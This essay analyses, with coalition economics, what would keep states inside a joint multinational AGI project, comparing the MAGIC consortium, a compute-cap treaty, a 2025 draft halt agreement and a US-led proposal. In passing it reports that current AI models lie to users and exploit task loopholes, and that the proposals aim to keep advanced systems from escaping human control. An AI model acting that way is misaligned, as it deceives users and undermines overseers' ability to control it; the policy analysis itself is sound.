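# Joint AGI projects that hold members by removing their solo options

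## What keeps a member in a joint project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several researchers and policy writers have proposed that states build it together in one multinational project instead of racing each other. Members would contribute compute (chips and the data centers that house them), researchers and money. Under some proposals, they would also ban frontier training at home, meaning the training of the most capable AI models. Proposals usually define frontier training by a threshold in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run. The project would hold a common pool of compute, researchers, know-how and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

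A government deciding whether to leave a joint project weighs its share of what the project will produce against its outside option, the best result it can get by leaving. That might mean taking up its solo option (running its own frontier program), joining a rival project or striking a separate deal. A member's exit value is what its outside option is worth on the day it leaves, and it depends heavily on what the member can take with it. Exit value is high if the government can leave with its chips, its engineers and a copy of the weights, and low if the chips are in another member's territory and the engineers would rather stay with the project.

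The members could sign a treaty that forbids leaving, but it is unclear who would enforce it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the same problem with pollution treaties. No third party can enforce them, so they have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member finds it worthwhile to stay. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, note that states do leave such agreements, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol and the United States did with the Paris Agreement.

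Most people who propose a joint AGI project argue from safety or control, not from what would keep members in. The idea that their proposals could hold a coalition together is inferred from coalition economics, which economists developed for price cartels, pollution treaties and bargaining between two parties.

### The stay rule

A member stays if its share of the project's value is at least its exit value. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a framework for modeling strategic scenarios, similarly defines a coalition as stable when each member expects to do at least as well by continuing to coordinate as by deviating alone. A government acts on its own estimate of what it could do outside the project, and that estimate may be wrong.

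A joint project can keep all its members only if its total value, V, is at least the sum of their exit values, because the shares add up to V and each share has to cover one member's exit value. If V is large enough, the members can pay everyone their exit value and divide the remainder however they like. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call a coalition that passes this test "potentially internally stable". It is only potentially stable because a poor division can still leave a member with less than its exit value. In their four-player example, one standard formula for splitting the gains produces no stable coalition when all players carry equal weight, but produces one when the weights differ.

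This analysis assumes that members can divide value and transfer it among themselves, like money. Revenue and access to models come close to fitting that assumption, but a military lead probably does not. The calculations below are therefore too simple to the extent that the project's value comes from a military lead.

### Three states and a pool

Take three states, A, B and C, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

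| | Race without a project | Share of the pool | Exit value with assets and know-how | Exit value after depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 120 | 40 |

In a race, A would get 40, B 20 and C 10. A joint project would be worth 100, perhaps because the three would stop duplicating each other's work and take fewer risks, and they agree to split it 50/30/20. All three join because each does better inside the project than in the race. The project therefore meets the entry condition, which requires that a state expect to do better by joining than by staying out.

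Some years later, each member still controls the chips it brought, its researchers can go home, and everyone has learned from everyone else. A could now get 60 by leaving, up from the 40 it expected in the original race, because its researchers would take with them what they learned from B's and C's. B could get 35 and C 25. All three would get more by leaving than their agreed shares. No new split could match what all three would get by leaving, since those amounts total 120 and there is only 100 to divide.

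The three states' exit values can add up to 120, even though the project is worth only 100, because each value assumes that only one member leaves. A gets 60 if it leaves while B and C carry on, and B gets 35 if it leaves while A and C carry on. The members cannot all collect these amounts at once. If all three left together, they would return to something like the original race, which was worth 70 between them.

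Whether a member stays therefore depends heavily on what it expects the others to do if it leaves. Grabisch and colleagues describe the range of assumptions in the literature on pollution treaties. In many models, the leaver assumes that the remaining coalition will stay together. In a rival tradition, it assumes that any departure will end the whole agreement, which makes leaving unattractive. Other models fall in between, with farsighted players who work out which others would follow them out or join. In the example, if A believed that its exit would end the project and restart the race on roughly the old terms, its exit value would be 40 instead of 60, and it would stay for a share of 50. By the same reasoning, B's exit value would be 20 and C's 10, so all three would stay under the original split without further measures.

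It would be unwise to rely on the threat that the project will dissolve and the old race resume if a member leaves. If A left, B and C would have to decide whether to dissolve a project that might still be well worth running, and A can foresee that they might keep it going. Members would also keep what they had learned from the project, so the new race would differ from the old one.

Testing only single departures can also make a coalition look more stable than it is. A and B might do better by leaving together, with most of the chips, than either would by leaving alone, and a test that moves one member at a time will miss this. Most of this literature uses the test from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which notes that exits in large blocks would need a different analysis.

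The last column of the table shows depletion, which lowers members' exit values by moving, locking or banning the resources that a solo program needs. The members might put their chips in data centers abroad, fit them with locks that no single state can open, or outlaw frontier training at home. Suppose this lowers the exit values to 25, 10 and 5. They now total 40, and the 50/30/20 split holds because each member's share is well above its exit value. Each exit value is also below what the same state would have got from the race, so a member that joins, gives up its assets and then leaves is worse off than if it had never joined.

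### Larger shares or lower exit values

A project that is about to lose a member can offer that member a larger share or reduce what it would gain by leaving. A larger share has to come from the other members. Raising A's share to 60 would leave 40 for B and C, whose exit values before depletion total 60, so the project would keep A but lose at least one of the others. The members could avoid this loss by raising the pool's value to 120, but a more productive project probably also teaches its members more that they could use outside it.

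If the exit values add up to no more than the total, adjusting shares is enough to keep every member. If they were 52, 28 and 15, for a sum of 95, A would leave at a share of 50, but a 53/29/18 split would keep everyone without anyone giving up chips. Eyckmans and Finus designed their sharing scheme for this kind of case. It stabilizes all the coalitions that shares alone can stabilize, but no others.

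Lowering members' exit values takes nothing from other members' shares, and the project can lower everyone's at once. To hold the 50/30/20 split, A's exit value only has to drop by 10, B's by 5 and C's by 5. The total of 20 is the amount by which the claims exceeded the pool. The depletion in the table removes 80, which leaves a margin of 60. A margin is useful because chips get cheaper, methods leak, and a rival project may appear and offer defectors good terms. But it also makes each member less secure, because the member has less to fall back on if the partners it now depends on demand better terms (economists call this hold-up) or if the state that hosts the data centers turns unfriendly.

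### Options that were never tempting

Under the stay rule, cutting a member's exit value does nothing to keep it in the project if that value is already below its share, because the member would stay anyway. It is less clear whether the cut would change the share itself by weakening the member's bargaining position when the partners negotiate terms.

Economists used to assume that any change in a party's outside option would change the deal. In the older method, each party gets the value of its outside option plus half of whatever is left over. If two parties divide 100, and one could get 30 elsewhere while the other could get nothing, the first receives 30 plus half of 70, or 65. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, analyzed the bargaining as a series of moves and predicted instead that an option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would actually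 go elsewhere. This is now known as the outside option principle. If the parties are equally patient, the one with an option worth 30 gets about 50, the same as with no option, because leaving for 30 would be worse than staying. If the option is worth 60, the other party has to concede 60 to prevent the holder from leaving. Cutting that option from 60 to 50 therefore reduces the holder's share by 10, but the holder loses nothing more if it is cut further, to 25 or to zero.

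*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a formal model of how outside options affect bargaining. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and each values a payment one round later at a fraction δ of its value today. Without outside options, the party that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). An outside option changes the outcome only if it is worth more than δ/(1 + δ). This threshold is about 0.49 when δ is 0.95, and it approaches one half as the parties become more patient.

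For depletion, this would mean that a cut is useful only if it brings a tempting option down to the level of the member's share. A government with few chips and no plausible solo program was never going to leave, so taking its remaining compute would not make it more loyal. In the invented example, all the cuts help somewhat because all three exit values started above the shares, but A's fall from 50 to 25 adds only to the margin.

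Experimental evidence for the principle is mixed. In laboratory tests by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, it predicted outcomes better than the older method did. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied more of the conditions, and its data largely refuted the theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behavior still tended to differ more where the theory predicted larger differences.

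The theory also has weaknesses. Its result depends on when a party may leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that nobody can leave without first hearing an offer from the other side. They report that if a party can leave right after its own offer is refused, several outcomes become possible, including some in which a bluff works. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who faces two buyers. The principle holds if the parties respond only to the current state of the bargaining, but a wide range of prices can result if they also respond to its history.

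In *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, Watson finds a case in which having an option can hurt the party that holds it. A manufacturer and an inventor divide 10, and the manufacturer can at any time launch the product under the old contract, taking 1 and leaving the inventor 9. Without that option, the manufacturer would get 5 by bargaining. With it, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the manufacturer gets only 1. This can happen because exercising the option wastes almost nothing, so the inventor has little reason to fear it. A member whose departure would do little harm to the joint project might be in a similar position.

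None of these models covers three or more states that divide the output of a shared AI program. The principle is a reason to doubt that more depletion always means more stability, but it can't be used to determine when further depletion stops helping.

### Why depletion helps only after entry

Depletion affects only states that have already joined. When A decides whether to join, it still has all its chips and researchers, so its alternative is the race, worth 40. A rule that will later reduce its exit value to 25 does not change that 40. If anything, the rule makes joining less attractive, because A can foresee the weaker position it would be in afterwards.

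Coalition theory tests the two decisions separately, using conditions that d'Aspremont and colleagues devised for price cartels. A cartel of *k* firms is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving the other *k* − 1 than by staying. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, as one of *k* + 1 members, than by staying out. Outsiders in this model always earn more than members, because they sell at the cartel's high price without restricting their own output. A member may still stay, since its departure would push the price down. In the paper's worked example, the only stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms. Grabisch and colleagues recount a similar result for pollution treaties. In the early models, including Barrett's, typically only two or three countries join, because each prefers to let the others pay for cleaner air.

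Grabisch and colleagues then add a cost of leaving, which does little to encourage entry in their example. The example has four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. With no cost of leaving, every path ends in a coalition of two. With a cost of at least 1.424 in the model's units, no country wants to leave any coalition, and an agreement of all four becomes stable. But once countries 1 and 2 have formed a pair, country 3 gets 2.557 by staying out and would get only 2.414 by joining. The cost of leaving would keep country 3 in a group of three if it were already there, but gives it no reason to join. A coalition of these three is therefore stable in the model, but no path leads to it.

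If countries look only one step ahead, the process still ends in a coalition of two about 81 percent of the time, based on the probabilities the paper assigns to each path. All four countries join in the other 19 percent, when the country that does not suffer from pollution moves first. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose the paths to full membership, since every country does at least as well there. The penalty in their model is a loss of money or reputation, and it falls only on a country that leaves. A state that hands over its compute loses it whether or not it later leaves, so it would probably hesitate more before joining.

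Entry also depends on how outsiders fare when others form a coalition. Cartels and pollution treaties benefit those who stay out, and Eyckmans and Finus observe that coalitions tend to be small in such cases. They expect large coalitions where outsiders are harmed, as they may be by a customs union with a common tariff. Weikard (2005) finds in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule* that if outsiders lose and the members divide the gains in the way that best keeps everyone in, the only stable coalition is the one that includes all players.

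The figure of 40 for A's alternative to joining a joint AGI project assumes that its refusal leads to a three-way race, but the alternative could be worth less or more. If B and C would go ahead without A, and A would fare badly against the pair, its alternative might be worth 30, and a share of 50 would look generous. If B and C would instead restrain themselves while A kept its own program and enjoyed a safer world, staying out might be worth 55, and A would decline. Proposals for a single consortium with a ban on all other frontier training would rule out this second case, if states could enforce the ban, because A could not keep its own program outside the consortium.

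## The case for one project and a ban on all others

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so, including their own companies. The paper justifies this on safety grounds, as a way to keep advanced systems from escaping human control. It expressly leaves political feasibility aside and includes no terms for withdrawal.

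### Why only one project

Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing an AI system after training, which some plans for governing AI rely on, is too late because the system may become dangerous during training. Someone would have to watch the work from the start, with the power to stop it. They conclude that this requires one central facility and a moratorium on development everywhere else.

They also argue that competition discourages caution, because a developer that keeps its systems off the internet or limits their compute ends up with a weaker product and loses customers to a less careful rival. A project without rivals could accept a weaker product. MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would slowly make them more capable only after proving them safe. If it could not,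 it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

The ban has to cover members as well as outsiders because a single member with its own program would bring the competition back. But safety only requires that no member runs a solo program now. Holding a coalition together also requires making it hard for a member to start one after leaving, and Hausenloy and colleagues did not design MAGIC for that purpose.

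The MAGIC proposal compares the project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. It notes that ITER is too costly and complex for any single nation to replicate. If the same were true of AI, no member would have a solo option worth taking. But private companies were already building the leading AI systems when MAGIC was proposed, and the proposal cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that probably about 30 actors could gather enough chips to train one. MAGIC's members would therefore have to remove their solo options deliberately, because cost alone would not rule them out as it does for fusion.

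### What each part takes from a solo program

The main rule bans training runs above a set size outside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The ban removes a state's solo option for as long as the state remains a member and obeys. After some years, the state would also have no recent frontier models of its own and fewer engineers who had built them, which would lengthen its recovery time (the time it needs to regain the capability that the pool had when the state left). But it would still have its chips. Once it left, the ban would no longer bind it, and it could start training as soon as it had assembled a team.

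Member governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers, to block any larger training run. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, since the companies already track the size of training runs for their own business. How much the ban lowers exit value depends on where the companies are based. A government whose developers rent from domestic companies can cancel the order on the day it leaves, but if they rent from companies in another member country, the block would stay in place.

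In the longer run, members would also keep a directory of AI chips, which most buyers in 2023 could purchase without anyone tracking them. The chips would stay where they are. If the directory is complete, which is difficult to prove, it would make it harder for a member to build up a secret reserve before leaving. It would also let the remaining members estimate how far a departing state could get on its own.

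Export controls would do more to reduce exit value. Members would block sales of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules. A state that left would presumably fall under the same controls. It could keep using the chips it had, but these usually last only a few years, and it could not import replacements. This would hurt a member that imports its chips far more than one with its own chip industry.

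Putting the single facility in a neutral location would prevent any large member from seizing the consortium's chips or model weights by taking over a building on its own territory. Hausenloy and colleagues want such a location and mention Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They also allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, which could put some of the chips and weights on the territory of a member that later wants to leave.

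Researchers could still carry knowledge home. MAGIC's scientists would therefore each know only part of the research and would sign non-disclosure agreements with penalties that include prison. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left. On paper, these rules would deny a solo program trained staff and know-how. But a government that had just left the consortium would have little reason to enforce a non-compete against the people it most wanted to hire.

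Sharing the benefits gives members a reason to stay without taking anything away from a solo program. The first benefits would be scientific results, perhaps an extension of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. These would cost almost nothing to share with one more member. If MAGIC later judged its general-purpose systems safe, members would also share the profits from them. A member that left would keep what it had already received but lose its claim to future results. MAGIC might also run a "compute bank" that members could use remotely, and it could cut off access for a state that left.

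In the invented example of three states, A's exit value was originally 40 and gained 20 from what its researchers learned in the project. MAGIC's secrecy and employment rules would reduce that gain, but much of the original 40 would remain because the proposal doesn't require A to hand over its chips.

### From a consortium to a treaty

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a companion policy paper that dates from October 2023 despite its printed year, explicitly exempts MAGIC from a cap that would bar everyone else from training above 10^24 FLOP. Companies could still develop AI between a lower "danger threshold" and the cap if they convinced a regulator that it was safe, and smaller projects would face no new rules. States that refused to join would face export controls on advanced hardware and possibly sanctions, while those that joined would get access to MAGIC's expertise. Leaving a regulated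 industry in place probably makes joining easier, but it also lets each member keep data centers and engineers that a solo program could later use.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) puts part of this plan into legal form. The draft sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP and the danger threshold at 10^21. It bans developing, possessing or using AI systems above the cap, so members would apparently have to give up large models they already had. But it only commits members to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, and does not create a consortium. The agency would enforce the treaty and study how to control powerful AI. Members could lift the cap if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such systems safely. Until the agency existed, members would be bound by the cap but have no joint project.

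The draft treaty would let a member leave six months after declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The member would not have to surrender any chips. The treaty would thus restrict a state's solo option during membership and restore most of it afterwards.

A later version of the idea replaces the single site with several and adds deterrence. An international organization would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and develop AI there, up to limits that it would adjust over time. It could stop dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. States could also intervene, at first through collective off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone, partly to keep the organization from becoming a tyranny. A state that left would have little frontier compute and would have to expect its former partners to disable whatever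 it built.

This version also deals with states that have not joined. A few willing countries, such as France and the United Kingdom, would start the organization and announce what kinds of AI development elsewhere would make them intervene. The announcement would make staying out look riskier, which would help meet the entry condition in a way depletion does not, but it might also provoke the states it was meant to attract.

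Supporters of this version expect rivalry to continue even among states with equally capable AI, because each would want to automate its industry and armed forces faster than the others. A joint project that shared its AI with members could therefore raise their exit values, because a member that left would still have the factories, robots and weapons it had built on its own territory with the project's help.

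### The objection to an exempt project

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also want every state to give up frontier training. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They list a joint global project, citing MAGIC, as one approach, but think the only acceptable one is to build no superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control.

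Their reason is that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human values. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and Scher and colleagues expect harder problems in more capable systems. International control would change who runs the training but would not supply the missing knowledge, so on this view an exempt project could be as dangerous as a national one.

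The strength of the objection depends on the source of the danger. A single project removes much of the risk if developers cut corners because they fear losing a race. But if even a careful developer would fail because the necessary methods do not exist, a monopoly mainly gives researchers more time, which they have to use for something other than building larger models. Hausenloy and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call current AI systems "black boxes" and want MAGIC to look for different designs, but they concede that there is little evidence yet that safer designs work.

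### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set out their alternative as a full draft agreement led by the United States and China. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold as MAGIC's, but exempts no project. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods from an approved list.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had published the weights of many of them. The agreement lets people keep using these models. To prevent large upgrades, it caps further training of any model that predates the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. A state that left would therefore start from the frontier as it stood when the agreement took effect.

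The agreement would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find and move such clusters. Scher and colleagues chose the limit by estimating how much computation someone could do below it. With optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, and a large data center could stay where it is if inspectors could monitor it.

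Limits on chips would not be enough if AI methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research into better AI chips and into training spread across many small sites. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Unlike a compute cap, the research rules are supposed to keep a member's engineers from making progress that they could use in a solo project after the member leaves.

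Unlike Hausenloy and colleagues, Scher and colleagues planned for departures. They worry that if one country withdrew and raced to superintelligence, others might follow, so they say the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal. Some of these would apply long before anyone leaves. The governing council could limit the production of AI chips so that no member stockpiles them for use after withdrawal. It would also have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment between members, after weighing the risk that the buyer would leave. Otherwise, a country could join, build a chip industry with its partners' help and then withdraw.

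A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either send its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, into custody approved by the council, or permanently disable them. If it later worked toward superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also describe stronger options they left out, including off-switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, and locks that need regular approval from several states.

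These barriers would be weakest against the two states that matter most. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus. The draft does not suspend the vote of a member that has announced it will leave, so either state could block a council decision against itself. If one kept its chips, the other could still take what the agreement calls protective action without the council's prior approval. In practice, the exit rule would depend on each state being willing to attack the other's data centers, or at least on each believing that the other would.

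Scher and colleagues also considered eliminating the chips. If the members shut down existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, compared with very little time if the chips were still running under supervision. Their proposal keeps the chips because people benefit from existing AI, and it relies on monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter recovery time.

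Scher and colleagues leave room for a joint project later. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution, a research field with a record of solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) over several years, and strong controls on misuse. Their staged plan also provides for pooled resources early on, so that countries can benefit from AI without fully independent programs. The two camps therefore disagree largely about timing. Hausenloy and colleagues would set up the joint project first and let it look for a safe way to build advanced AI, while Scher and colleagues would have the world find one, possibly over decades, before anyone trains such systems.

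### What the monopoly camp can reply

Miotti's policy paper predates the 2025 objection but comes closest to answering it. MAGIC would be exempt from the cap, but it could build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had what he calls "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly say that MAGIC should stop if it cannot prove a system safe. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for stopping AI development and withdrawing models from use, and regulators would test that system in regular drills.

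A defender of MAGIC could add that somebody has to do the research a halt depends on, and a secure laboratory with the best researchers and no competitors seems a reasonable place for it. If that laboratory already existed when the evidence arrived, the world would avoid a new argument about who should build the first systems.

The reply's weak point is that nobody knows what the evidence would look like. Miotti writes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate that an advanced system is safe, and he offers his criteria only as illustrations. If MAGIC applied the rule strictly, it would build nothing beyond current capabilities for a long time, and it would differ from the 2025 agreement mainly in having a research laboratory. It would become the project that Scher and colleagues warn about if it applied the rule loosely. MAGIC would face some pressure to do so, because many members would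 have joined for benefits that only more capable systems can deliver.

### Leaving a monopoly and leaving a halt

| | MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Compute-cap treaty, Miotti | 2025 agreement, Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier project | From the start | Members promise to negotiate over an agency | Only as a condition for lifting the restrictions |
| Members' own chips | Stay with their owners, listed in a directory | Stay with their owners; members report large concentrations | Larger clusters go into monitored facilities |
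| Researchers | Secrecy agreements and non-compete clauses for MAGIC's staff | No employment limits | Research bans, interviews and employment checks |
| Notice before leaving | No rule | 6 months | 12 months |
| Chips after leaving | No rule, but export controls block replacements | No surrender | Removed from the country or permanently disabled |

As written, the 2025 agreement lowers exit values the most and the compute-cap treaty lowers them the least. But under the stay rule, a member also considers what it gets by staying, and the proposals may rank differently on that. A successful MAGIC would give members scientific results and, later, profits. A halt would give them safety and supervised access to existing AI.

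A departing state would also face different competition under the two designs. If it left a successful MAGIC, it would probably come second, because the consortium would already have more chips and better models. If it left a halt, nobody else would be building frontier AI, at least at first, so a government that believed it could control the AI it built might expect a very large advantage.

Whether a government would leave a halt depends heavily on what it believes about the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values membership at 20 and building superintelligence alone at 100 if that goes well. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and counts a catastrophe as a loss of L. If we ignore punishment and the chance of failure, leaving is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × L, which is more than 20 if L is below 700. If the government puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1 percent,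 it leaves unless L is above 7,900. Scher and colleagues would set L far higher than either figure, since they are talking about human extinction. They expect world leaders to do the same once those leaders understand the danger, but admit that the American and Chinese governments were not sufficiently worried in mid-2025.

Now suppose the same government belongs to a successful MAGIC. Staying is worth 50 if the joint project goes well. A solo program would come second, so it is worth only 40 even if it succeeds. If the two are equally risky, the government does better by staying however large L is, because leaving brings a smaller prize and does not end the risk from the joint project. The monopoly therefore gives the government a reason to stay even if it isn't convinced that superintelligence is dangerous. That reason exists only because MAGIC is building frontier AI, which Scher and colleagues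 object to.

If MAGIC kept strictly to Miotti's rule and the evidence of safety never came, this advantage would disappear. Members would receive some scientific results from narrow systems but little of the promised economic value, and a state that left would have few competitors at the frontier, as it would under a halt. It would also keep its chips, because MAGIC has no rule for taking them away.

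## The case for a project led by the United States

MAGIC would need every major power to give up its own frontier program, and Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill puts political feasibility first among his criteria and proposes a project that the United States would lead and largely control. His model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. He presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

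MacAskill wants one project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, so that its developers can slow down or pause while AI is rapidly improving itself. He also wants to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. He says little about what would keep the members together, except that he worries the United States might seize the project's data centers once AGI exists. His other terms would also affect members' reasons to stay, though this is an inference rather than something he says.

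### Members, equity and the ban

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, because he thinks China would be more likely to join without it. Taiwan and China could both join later as non-founding members, and very large companies could buy equity too.

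| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All states in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| For sale in stages to non-founding members | 23% | Only for states, not for companies |

Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved the run. They would also accept oversight to verify that the model was not becoming able to automate AI research. The threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so members' companies could keep building fairly large models of their own. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half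 in other founding countries.

Members would get a share of the profits, a say in decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. A non-member state could be "in good standing" if it verifiably stayed below the training threshold and did not attack members. It would receive part of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other states from AI-related trade.

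### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and MacAskill gives the United States 52 percent. The United States could therefore pass these decisions even if every other member objected, and the other members could pass nothing without its support.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The United States alone would be about 14.7 percentage points short. The other eight founders hold 15 points, so all nine together would just reach two-thirds, with 67 percent. If a founder with an average holding of 1.9 points refused, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group. MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, which means the United States and at least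 five others. Any four of the other eight could therefore block a major decision.

The draft treaty in his appendix leaves out the founders' test, which could let the United States amend the treaty alone. Equity held by companies carries no votes. If the project counts only voting equity, the United States, with 52 points, would have the two-thirds needed for an amendment whenever voting equity came to 78 points or less. If companies bought all 23 points on sale, voting equity could not exceed 77. The project could prevent this by keeping the founders' test or by measuring the two-thirds against all equity, including shares without votes.

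The training ban also looks weaker for the United States than for anyone else. The draft lets the project change the 10^27 threshold and approve individual runs above it, and it lists neither power as a major decision. If both are ordinary decisions, the United States could approve its own frontier program, subject to the required oversight, and refuse everyone else's. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. Making approvals and threshold changes major decisions would at least force the United States to find allies before exempting itself.

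### Whose options would shrink

The United States would have the highest exit value. If it left, it would have half of the project's compute on its territory and probably most of the engineers who had built the models, since the most likely contractors are American or American-owned. Suppose the project had three times the compute of a solo American program. Half would be 1.5 times what the United States would have had alone, so without further controls it could leave with more compute than if it had never joined. As safeguards, MacAskill proposes kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use and encrypted weights split among the founders.

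The other half of the compute would be spread over as many as eight countries, with about 6 percent of the total in each. A government such as New Zealand's could do little with that share, even if it kept the chips. It probably had no solo option worth taking before it joined, so by the outside option principle, removing more of its resources would do little to make it stay.

The chip-supply countries have a different kind of outside option. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The country could sell those machines to a rival project or refuse to sell them at all. MacAskill hopes for commitments that the most advanced chips will go only to the joint project, and that suppliers will not sell to states in bad standing. While they lasted, these commitments would restrict what a supplier could offer a rival, but its factories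 and skilled workers would stay where they are. If it left the project, the remaining members could refuse to sell it chips, but it could withhold the machines they use to make more.

For a small member, the most attractive alternative might be to leave quietly. The draft treaty has no terms for withdrawal, but a former member that respected the training limit would seem to qualify for good standing. It would lose its vote and the right to buy frontier chips, but keep a claim on the 10 percent of equity set aside for non-members in good standing. It would therefore lose less by leaving than under a design that cut former members off from every benefit. Its departure also need not start a race, because it would lose its remaining benefits if it began frontier training.

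### Bringing in the United States

The financial terms alone would not persuade the United States to join. With 52 percent of the equity, it would come out ahead only if the joint project were worth at least 1.9 times as much as an American one, after costs. Cost-sharing, the first inducement MacAskill lists, does not change this by itself, because the United States would give up the same proportion of the returns as of the costs. Cost-sharing would help if the United States could not raise the money alone. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks governments may struggle to put that much into a single project.

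The better inducements are things a solo program could not easily get. Allied governments could promise American buyers priority for chips and help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. Some researchers, both foreign and American, might also work for a shared project but not for one that would make the United States dominant. MacAskill counts checks and balances as another attraction, since they reduce the risk that one actor gains too much power. These checks would benefit American citizens, but a president who wanted to act without constraints would see them as a drawback.

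He also lists threats that other countries could make if the United States preferred to go alone:

- Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment is the most credible of them, but it would work slowly. Without new lithography machines, the United States would still have its existing chips and factories. The founding group also lacks Taiwan, so it could not by itself cut off TSMC's chips.
- Selling to China instead would hurt the United States more, but it would strengthen a country that several of the founders also fear.
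- Governments could ban their citizens from American AI projects or close their markets to American AI. The bans would be hard to enforce on people already living in the United States, and closing a market becomes more expensive for the country that does it as the products improve.
- Cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or war are hard to imagine from the proposed founders, most of which rely on American military protection. MacAskill attributes such threats only to "some countries".
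- An "Airbus for AGI" would be a rival program, named after the aircraft maker that European countries built up to compete with American companies. MacAskill thinks it could work if AGI is still far off. If AGI is close, the allies would have too little time.

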